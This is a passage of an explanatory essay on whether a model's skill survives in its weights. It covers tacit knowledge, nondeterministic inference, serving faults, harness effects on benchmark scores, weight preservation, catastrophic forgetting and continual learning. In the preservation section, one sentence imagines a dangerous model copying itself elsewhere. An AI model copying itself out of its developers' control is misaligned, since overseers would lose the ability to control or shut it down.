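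The companies ran these tests themselves, on tasks they selected, and none of the tests showed skill close to a good welder's. The robots also rely mainly on sight, and a recording of camera images and joint positions may miss what a craftsman feels through his fingertips. But the tests are enough to refute the idea that weights cannot store any bodily skill. Shapin is right that nobody can learn to ride a bicycle from written instructions, but his observation does not apply to these robots, because their developers never tried to put the skill into instructions.

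### Is it tacit knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about whether a network that has such skills knows anything, even tacitly. Polanyi thought of knowing as something done by a person, who attends to things and takes responsibility for her judgement. A network might behave the same way without there being anyone who attends or judges. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences, but they compare the line-breaking experiment with blindsight, in which people with brain damage can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing.

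Around 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a definition of tacit knowledge that does not mention experience. On his account, a system tacitly knows a rule only if a single internal state is responsible for all the behaviour that fits the rule. A machine that answers a thousand sums correctly because it has stored each answer separately does not tacitly know the rules of addition, even though its behaviour fits them. Davies thought that the neural networks of the time did not meet this condition. In a 2025 paper, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding argues that current language models can meet it.

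Some of the evidence supports her. The model used its feature for 6 plus 9 in working out sums, observation times and publication years, so it had not learned each of these separately. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-space direction for France with the one for China, the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. However, across countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. On Davies's definition, a model may well have tacit knowledge of some rules and merely imitate other rules.

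Collins raises a different objection in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He accepts that machines could in principle reproduce bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle. But riding in traffic also requires understanding how other road users behave and what they expect, which differs between countries and changes over time. Collins argues that this knowledge belongs to a society, and that individuals acquire it and keep it current by taking part in social life, which computers do not do in the way people do.

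Language models have weakened this objection, because their training text records a great deal of social life. They follow many unwritten conventions that Collins might once have expected them to get wrong, such as how formally to reply to a letter of complaint. But his point about keeping up still applies. A model with fixed weights has learned the conventions of the period its training data covers, and even an exact copy of it will not keep up when those conventions change.

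A network's weights can hold a working method that nobody has stated, and an engineer can preserve that method by copying the weights, without settling whether the network knows anything. The question matters more to someone who has to rely on the network in unfamiliar conditions. If they credit it with an expert's tacit knowledge, they may also assume that it will notice, as the expert would, when that knowledge no longer applies.

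## How exact is a copy of a model, and what does it leave out?

A copy of a model with exactly the same weights as the original may still give different answers or do worse at a task. It therefore helps to distinguish between identical weights, identical outputs and identical performance.

Engineers can check that a copy of a model's weights is exact by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from each file. A common kind, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit code. Two different files have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of sharing a code by accident, so if the codes match, the weights are identical for every practical purpose.

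The output, *y*, depends on more than the weights:

*y* = *G*(*w*, *x*, *e*)

Here *w* is the weights, *x* is the exact text that reaches the model, and *e* is the hardware, software and settings used for the calculation. A checksum of the weights tests only *w*. Performance is the average score of the outputs over a set of tasks. Different outputs can be equally good, and a system that occasionally fails badly can still have a respectable average.

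### Why identical weights can give different answers

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

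A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word fragment, or token. Normally the software picks at random among the likely ones, so even the original model can answer the same question differently each time. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should in principle get the same answer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a model with published weights, was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

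A language model can answer the same question differently because a server handles several people's requests together, in a batch, and splits its long sums differently for large and small batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so other people's questions can change the rounding in an answer. Where two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change is enough to swap them. Many engineers had blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but the researchers found that this plays no part when a language model answers questions.

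The researchers rewrote the operations involved so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This slowed the system. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open program for running language models, has adopted the method.

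Even then, a different processor or a new version of the software may round differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the batch size, or the number or type of processors, could change a model's answers significantly. Models that reason at length before answering were especially sensitive, because a rounding difference near the start can change all the reasoning that follows. For these models, the differences affected accuracy as well as wording.

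Low precision makes such differences more likely. Many models calculate in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, whereas the usual 32-bit format keeps about seven. Some companies also round the weights to save memory, which engineers call quantisation. At four bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights shrinks from 200 gigabytes to 50. The result is no longer an exact copy. Anyone who has the file could detect this with a checksum, but customers who use the model over the internet don't have the file.

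### Faults in the serving system

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude models noticed that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the serving system, the hardware and software that run a model's weights and return its answers, and not to any fault in the weights.

One fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests, until a routine change to the distribution of traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period. Some were affected repeatedly, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. On Amazon's cloud service, which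 offers the same model, misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of requests.

Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The remaining fault appeared after engineers removed a workaround. In December 2024 they had found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token, and had added the workaround to prevent this. The cause was that some steps of the calculation used 16 bits and others 32, so they could rank different tokens first. In August 2025 the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But like the impurity in Fogbank, the workaround had a useful effect that nobody knew about. It had been hiding an error in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and without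 it that method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

Anthropic's routine tests missed the three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong. A checksum would not have revealed the faults either, since it would have matched throughout. But the engineers fixed all three by changing the software, without retraining, whereas a factory whose workers have lost a skill cannot recover it so easily.

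### One model at many hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so other companies can run them and sell access. On 15 November 2025 it sent the same 4,000 requests to several of these companies and published the results in *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The requests tested tool calls, the structured instructions a model outputs to have another program do something, such as search the web.

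Moonshot measured how many of a host's tool calls followed the required format. It also measured whether the model called a tool on the same occasions as it did on Moonshot's own service, using the score

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, and *R* is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly, the score averaged only 84%, because the software was choosing tokens at random. It therefore accepted anything above 80%.

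For the 0905 version of K2, five outside hosts formatted every tool call correctly, but the lowest-scoring host formatted only 71.96% correctly. One host scored 50.6% for calling tools on the right occasions, and its model made 644 calls, compared with 1,274 by Moonshot's. Another host formatted every call correctly but scored 69.5% for calling tools on the right occasions.

Moonshot's results call for some caution because it competes with these hosts and used its own service as the standard. The results also cannot show whether a host had quantised the weights or was running an exact copy badly. But an engineer working with vLLM, another open program for running models, had the published weights and could trace the causes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the engineer at first got only 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service.

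Most of the failures came from the template, a small file of rules for laying out a conversation before the model receives it. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn because the template had not declared the setting for it in a form vLLM's security rules accepted, so the model tended to continue in plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form the template could not handle, which put stray code into the text. Finally, the model sometimes copied the format of incorrect labels on earlier tool calls, and vLLM rejected the result. Moonshot's own service avoided this by correcting old labels before the model received them.

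After Moonshot changed the template, successful calls rose to about 1,000. About a quarter of the calls still failed the format check, often because the model called a tool that wasn't listed in the request. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents this, but vLLM had no equivalent. Four of the commercial hosts had format scores of 72% or 73%, close to the 76% Moonshot recorded for vLLM, so they may also have lacked such a component.

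Moonshot's engineers had no obvious reason to mention that their service tidied up old labels, just as the builders of a working laser had no reason to mention the length of a lead. Anyone who had downloaded K2 before the correction had a perfect copy of the weights but a faulty template. A later article, Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), traces many early complaints to hosts or users who had chosen the wrong settings for picking tokens. The company now includes long mathematics problems in its tests, because short ones can miss the damage from quantisation. The article concludes that the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly must be open too.

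### How much depends on the harness?

To carry out a long task, a model also needs a harness, which consists of the tools, instructions and memory management that developers place around it. The harness determines what the model receives at each step, and can affect the model's performance more than any of the faults described above.

The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026 the foundation that runs the test published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports one model's results on two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% on one and 99.9% on the other. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting, but the gap between the harnesses is large at every setting.

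| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it gets too long. The best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 on the Standard harness.

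OpenAI had described the same problem two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh every time it acted. In long games, the harness also discarded the record of Sol's earliest moves. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and turned on condensing.

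OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself, on games that are not public. The results are still easy to misread. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol, which came from a different harness. On that harness, called Standard, Astra's best score was 62.7%.

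The Provider Adapter lets Astra keep using what it has already worked out, but gives it no knowledge of the games. The skill is therefore in the weights, although it shows only in a suitable harness. Someone who restored the weights in twenty years and ran them in a poor harness could easily conclude that the model had never been much good. They could correct the mistake, as OpenAI did with Sol, by reading the records of play and noticing what the model was missing.

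### How can a model still be lost?

A developer can delete the last copy of a model's weights, by accident or to save space. This is easy to avoid because extra copies are inexpensive to store. Users more often lose access to a model because the developer stops running it.

In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early model for writing computer code. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, from AI Snake Oil, found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Without Codex, other researchers could not have repeated these experiments. If they had used a newer model and got a different result, they could not have known whether the original paper was wrong or the models differed.

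After complaints, OpenAI said it would keep Codex running for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers had to apply for access, which OpenAI promised only for a limited time. The company's status page records a 15-minute failure of a Codex model on 2 June, ten weeks after the planned shutdown date (*Outage on code-davinci-002*, 2023). So the weights had survived, but a researcher whose application failed lost access to the model just as if OpenAI had deleted them.

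In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the value of old models to researchers and to users who like them and, more speculatively, the models' possible welfare.

Keeping a model is much cheaper than running it. Anthropic says it still has to retire models because the cost of offering them to the public rises roughly in line with their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but made an exception by keeping it available. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model and developers can ask for access, but the company does not promise the same for other models.

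A company that bought Anthropic or wound it up might not consider itself bound by Anthropic's promise. The promise covers the weights and a final interview with each model, but does not mention the serving software or the harness.

Other developers seem to have promised less. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (November 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. This is one observer's impression, and a company may well keep its old weights without saying so. Companies that publish their weights, as Moonshot does, have less need to make such a promise, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it.

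A surviving file of weights is useless without a description of the network's formula and the table that converts text into tokens, so losing these records could be as bad as losing the weights. Obsolete hardware is a smaller problem, because the calculation is ordinary arithmetic and engineers can rewrite the software for new machines. Anthropic already runs its models on three makes of processor. But two of its three faults in 2025 arose only on Google's processors, so moving a model to different hardware can introduce errors.

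A developer may have good reason to destroy a model. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a model that proves severely dangerous, for example because it can help people make biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, since an outsider could steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. In such a case, he thinks Anthropic should break its promise to preserve model weights.

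### Can the developers make another one?

Training a model takes skills that the model's weights do not necessarily include. Staff have to choose and clean the data, keep a computation running on thousands of processors for weeks, and recognise early signs that it is going wrong. They can write down some of this knowledge, but part of it comes from experience.

In late 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, suggested that such skill can decline. He said on a podcast, according to Analytics India Magazine, that the company had focused on reasoning for two years and had "lost a little bit of muscle" in pre-training and post-training. Pre-training is the long first stage, when a model learns to predict text, and post-training is the training that follows. Chen added that OpenAI was rebuilding these skills and already seeing significant gains.

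If Chen was right, OpenAI got worse at pre-training while it still had the models it had already trained. But "muscle" is vague, and he may have meant that fewer people were working on pre-training or that managers were paying it less attention, not that anyone had forgotten how to do it. He was also explaining how OpenAI would respond to a strong new model from Google.

OpenAI had also run into new problems. The Decoder described reports that some of OpenAI's improvements to pre-training stopped working when it scaled them up for GPT-5. A team can have this problem without having lost any skill, because nobody has trained a model of that size before. Similarly, economists studying production of the Lockheed L-1011 found that some of the apparent forgetting was unfamiliarity with a new version of the aircraft.

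Staff also leave. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* reports the departure of a researcher who played a key part in building GPT-4 and belonged to the core group behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Other senior staff left too. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), based on interviews with ten current and former employees, attributes the departures to a shift of resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Chen disputed this, saying that long-term research still took most of the company's computing power and investment.

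None of these reports shows that OpenAI can no longer do something it once could. Tworek's colleagues presumably learned a good deal from him, and if he joins another company, the field will keep his knowledge even though OpenAI loses it. Less than a year after Chen's remark, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than any it had at the time of the remark. The company either recovered what it had lost or managed without it, although outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from pre-training.

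Some of this know-how may end up in weights. Chen told the newspaper that OpenAI was working towards an "automated researcher". A model that could plan and run its successor's training would preserve part of the skill that now depends on staff, though only for the methods and machines it had learned to use.

### What can an archive prevent?

An archive can make the accidental loss of a finished model very unlikely if more than one organisation keeps a copy. For people to use the model later, the archive also needs the network's formula, the table of tokens, the template, the settings for choosing tokens, the serving software and the best available harness. These are all files, so engineers can copy them as exactly as the weights.

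The archive should also include a set of test questions with the original system's answers, preferably several for each question. Engineers who restore the model can then tell ordinary variation from a fault, much as Intel's engineers compare measurements from two factories. Moonshot has published half of its 4,000 test requests, with its own results, partly for this purpose. Without the original answers, engineers might mistake a fault in the restored system for a limit of the model.

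The owner of an archive can still deny others access to it, as researchers who relied on Codex found. An archive is also a poor substitute for people who know how to train models. Training data, code and logs of failed runs would save their successors much relearning, but only for problems recorded in the logs. The surest way to keep the skill is to keep using it, as in shipyards and aircraft factories. The large AI companies train new models all the time, so they are more likely to lose a neglected speciality than the ability to train models altogether.

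## Does a model keep its skill when it is trained further?

Teaching a model something new may make it worse at things it could already do, because training usually changes the weights that hold its existing skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first described it in small networks in the late 1980s. A saved checkpoint that nobody trains further keeps its skill even while it sits idle, unlike a factory, which can lose expertise when production slows.

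### How new training overwrites an old skill

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show the problem. It takes two numbers and produces

*y* = *ax*₁ + *bx*₂

Suppose task A is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and task B is to answer 3 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the model does task A perfectly but answers 1 on task B, where its squared error is (3 − 1)² = 4.

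A developer now trains the model on task B alone. In task B, *x*₂ is 0, so the weight *b* has no effect and training changes only *a*. With a step size of 0.25, the first update raises *a* from 1 to 2, and later updates bring it close to 3.

| | *a* | *b* | Error on task A | Error on task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After many updates | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
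| After training on both tasks | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Each update that reduced the error on task B raised the error on task A, because both tasks use *a*. The last row shows that two weights are enough for both tasks, so the model lost its skill at task A only because the training did not account for that task.

### How much do language models forget?

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion weights, kept its skills when trained further. They trained separate copies on chemistry questions, on choosing the right software tool for a request, and on clinical reasoning, using supervised fine-tuning, the standard method, which trains a model to reproduce examples of good answers. Then they gave each copy six older tests of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, programming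 and following instructions.

| Training task | New task: before → after | Average on older tests: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 → 66.2 | 65.5 → 53.4 |
| Tool use | 42.9 → 63.2 | 65.5 → 56.0 |
| Medicine | 30.1 → 35.5 | 65.5 → 60.2 |

The averages hide very uneven losses. After the chemistry training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3, while one of the common-sense scores rose slightly.

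Developers can easily miss such losses if they test only a few abilities. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (*CapTrack*, 2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal and medical material. After legal training, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on tasks in other languages. Llama models lost as much as 29.4% on those tasks. Gemma models became much more likely to refuse a request that left out some detail. Larger models did not consistently forget less than smaller ones.

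In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They compared published models before and after further training, in almost 30 combinations of model and method. For each one, they counted the questions that the model answered correctly before the training but not after, because remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another. They also corrected for lucky guesses, since a model that scores 80% on a test with four options per question has probably got about 7% of the answers right by guessing.

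Most of the models forgot little or a moderate amount, with the largest losses in knowledge of culture. One exception was the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which forgot a good deal in many subjects. Many models improved at mathematics and logic, but some that were specialised for programming became worse at following instructions. When asked who had been president of the United States, such a model might answer and then continue with computer code.

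These results are compatible with the heavier losses in the other experiments. Harmon and colleagues studied models that developers had chosen to release, and developers are unlikely to release a model that has plainly collapsed. *Thomson*, a 2026 paper on adapting large models, describes forgetting in these models as usually a slow loss of particular abilities, which is harder to detect than a sudden collapse.

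A model that answers wrongly after further training may still have the skill in its weights. In the CapTrack experiments, supervised training on legal material reduced the Llama models' instruction-following by 13.5%. Later training, in which the models learned to prefer the better of two answers, restored instruction-following to within 1.7% of its original level. The supervised training may have left the skill in place but made the models less likely to use it, or the models may have relearned it during the later training.

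### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that somebody else supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared the two methods in *RL's Razor* (2025), training a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

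They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on the older tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics. The trade-off remained on the chemistry task when they used models with 7 or 14 billion weights.

The researchers found that they could predict forgetting from how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task. They measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

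*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) ln [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) is the probability after training. The sum covers all possible answers, and the researchers averaged it over many questions. If training changes nothing, *D* is zero.

They explored the reason with a small network that recognised clothes and handwritten digits. Its new task was to answer an even digit with any even digit, and an odd digit with any odd digit. Suppose the network starts by giving each of the five even digits a probability of 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards all five, so it can leave these probabilities unchanged, which keeps *D* at zero. A supervisor who labels every even digit "0" might push the probability of 0 to 98% and leave 0.5% for each of the others. The network is no more correct than before, but *D* is now about 2.6.

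A curve based on *D* explained 96% of the variation in how much this network forgot about clothes, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would require the smallest shift, and trained the network on those with supervised training. It forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so supervised training need not cause heavy forgetting if the examples are close to what the model would already do.

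Later findings are mostly consistent with this. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised training on nearly every test of knowledge, mathematics and programming. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but taught it the new task more slowly. However, Harmon and colleagues found similar amounts of forgetting from the two methods in the published models they examined. Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to score answers, which is much easier to devise for a sum than for a letter.

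### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight model, this brings both errors to zero (last row of the table). But the developer needs the old data, and the amount to rehearse grows as the model learns more. General examples are not a reliable substitute. When Thede and colleagues trained models on a general collection instead of their legal one, some abilities declined less and others declined more.

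A developer without the old data can limit how far the weights move. One method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

*L* = *L*(new) + *c* Σ *m*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Here *w*ᵢ\* is the old value of a weight, *m*ᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty protects the old skill but makes the new one harder to learn. For example, if the penalty held *a* at 1 in the two-weight model, the model would never learn task B.

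Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small added module. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two narrow grids of numbers to a large grid of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, which has 16.8 million weights, a module of rank 16 has about 131,000. Removing the module restores the old model exactly, but while it is in place it affects old tasks as well as new ones. Thede and colleagues found that larger modules learned more and forgot more. A company with many modules also has to choose the right one for each request.

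In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues built a model with a million memory slots that uses only a few of them at a time. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts by changing only slots that the model used heavily for a new fact but seldom for ordinary text. Its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. A comparable model's score fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. The method needs a model with such slots, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding them to existing models, again with little forgetting.

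External memory leaves the weights unchanged. Software stores documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. Shenfeld and colleagues asked their model about natural disasters that happened after its training. When they supplied the right article every time, the model answered 91% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers about the articles. A real system also has to find the right article, and reading it takes computing time and space in the input. Like other written records, the documents suit facts and procedures better than tacit skill.

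Finally, a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, which restores the old skill completely but discards everything the model has learned since. In the two-weight model, *a* goes back to 1 and the error on task B goes back to 4. A company can keep both versions and send each request to the better one, but neither version can do a job that needs both skills.

### Losing the ability to learn

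Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Psychologists had noticed it in simple networks around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed how severe it could be in modern ones. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and sometimes worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

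Dohare and colleagues prevented this by resetting a tiny proportion of the network's least-used units to random values at every step. Their experiments measured learning but not whether the network kept old skills. A rarely used unit might be part of a rarely needed skill, so resetting it could conceivably cause some forgetting.

Researchers have since asked whether language models have the same problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on a repeating cycle of eight languages. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away.

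All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The smallest slowed after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights slowed after the seventh, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens. At first, the largest model became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese because training on the other languages helped. Larger models took longer to slow down, but the delay grew more slowly than their size.

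*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that smoother changes between tasks reduce the loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still saw some loss when they mixed the languages throughout. Today's leading models are far larger than any in these experiments, so nobody knows how much training would noticeably impair them. An early checkpoint also helps here, because it preserves the model's ability to learn as well as its skills at the time.

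### Can a model learn on the job?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in 2025 that human employees are valuable partly because they build on what they learn at work, and that language models lack this ability. A new employee may be of little use for months, but she learns from her mistakes and comes to understand how the workplace operates. A model may adapt within one conversation and then lose what it has learned when the conversation ends. Patel compared correcting a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at his first mistake and having the next one play from written notes about what went wrong.

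Patel's comparison is about tacit knowledge. If he is right, a model's weights may never include what an experienced employee knows about a particular workplace, such as which supplier's promises to doubt. Copying the weights would then preserve only the general skill. A harness can save notes between sessions, and a computer can copy those exactly too, but they contain only what a person or the model has managed to put into words.

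Shenfeld and colleagues reported some of the best results of 2026 with self-distillation fine-tuning, a method that uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and an expert's example answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but nobody has to devise a scoring rule.

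After chemistry training, the model averaged 64.5 on the older tests, compared with 65.5 before training and 53.4 after supervised fine-tuning. It also scored higher on chemistry than it did with supervised fine-tuning, 70.2 compared with 66.2. When the researchers taught one model all three tasks in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning the earlier skills declined as soon as the next task began.

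This is good evidence that a model can add skills to its weights without losing many old ones. But three tasks are far fewer than an employee learns in a career, and the model still forgot some of its earlier skills, with its score for following instructions falling from 74.3 to 66.8 after chemistry training. The method also took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and it worked less well with a model of 3 billion weights, which was too weak to teach itself. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) gives a more cautious view of such methods and examines how they fail in models that reason at length.

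The experiments also leave much of Patel's objection unanswered. For the medical task, the researchers had about 20,000 prepared examples. An employee may get only a few corrections a week, some of them wrong, and has to work out what each one implies. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from flawed examples and ordinary conversations to future work. Late in 2025, Patel himself expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year, but thought it might take another five to ten years for models to learn as well as people do.

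If models start to learn at work, copies in different workplaces will learn different things and stop being identical. A company that wants every copy to benefit from what the others learn will have to pool the records and train again, or find a reliable way to combine the copies' changed weights.

### A skill in the archive but not in the current model

Developers often avoid these difficulties by discarding the old network and training a new one on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to add a large amount of new data, despite the expense. The new network keeps nothing from the old one, so it acquires an old skill only if its own training teaches that skill. The skill may therefore survive in an archived checkpoint but be missing from the model people use.

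Newer releases sometimes perform worse. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4. When they asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. The drop is partly explained by the June version being less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step, so it may have kept more of the skill than its score suggests. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI had changed the model.

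The cause is clearer when other developers adapt a published model. *Made in Hungary* (2026) compares models trained further on Hungarian with the models they started from. Some loss appeared on every test except a set of difficult science questions, on which the adapted model ChatPULI did about as well as the original Llama 3.1. Anyone who needs the lost abilities can go back to the original Llama, because its weights are public.

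An archived model can also help to repair a newer one. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that uses the original model as a teacher after fine-tuning, to restore what the new version has forgotten. After chemistry training, the method raised the average score on older tests from 53.4 to 60.2, recovering just over half of the drop from the original 65.5. Developers can attempt such a repair only after somebody notices that a skill is missing, and a rarely needed skill may be gone for years before anyone asks for it.

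## What is exact retention worth to a learner that needs far more data than a person?

A saved checkpoint can keep a model's skill indefinitely, but training the model usually takes far more data than a person would need. Whether exact copying makes up for this depends on how many copies people use, how long the skill stays useful, and whether anyone can collect the data at all.

### The case for a large advantage

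In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages that he expected digital minds to have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. Most concern matters such as processing speed and storage, but two concern how skill passes from one mind to another. A computer can make as many accurate copies of a program as its hardware has room for, whereas a human child starts out helpless and remembers nothing its parents learned. Copies could also pool their memories. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of one program synchronising regularly, so that each had everything any of the others learned in the previous hour. He added that machines could do this only if they stored their memories in the same format.

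Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compared the cost of raising a child with the cost of copying a digital mind. Raising a child in the United States then cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and many people start productive work only in their twenties. Copying a digital mind would cost no more than the hardware to run it. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson, who expects owners to keep making copies until another copy would earn only enough to pay for its own hardware. Sotala also thought minds might share single skills, but only to the extent that a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind.

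Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to establish modern neural networks, offers a reason why people cannot copy skill exactly. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he contrasts mortal with immortal computation. A mortal computer learns to exploit the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain does. It can use very little power, but its knowledge is useless in any other machine and disappears when the hardware fails. A younger machine can only learn to mimic the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Immortal computation runs on digital computers, which use more energy and need precise manufacturing, but any of them can run exactly the same model.

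Hinton thinks exact copying also explains how chatbots learned thousands of times more than any one person. Identical copies of a model can each train on different data and then average the changes to their weights. For example, if one copy would raise a weight by 0.2 and another would raise it by 0.4, both raise it by 0.3.

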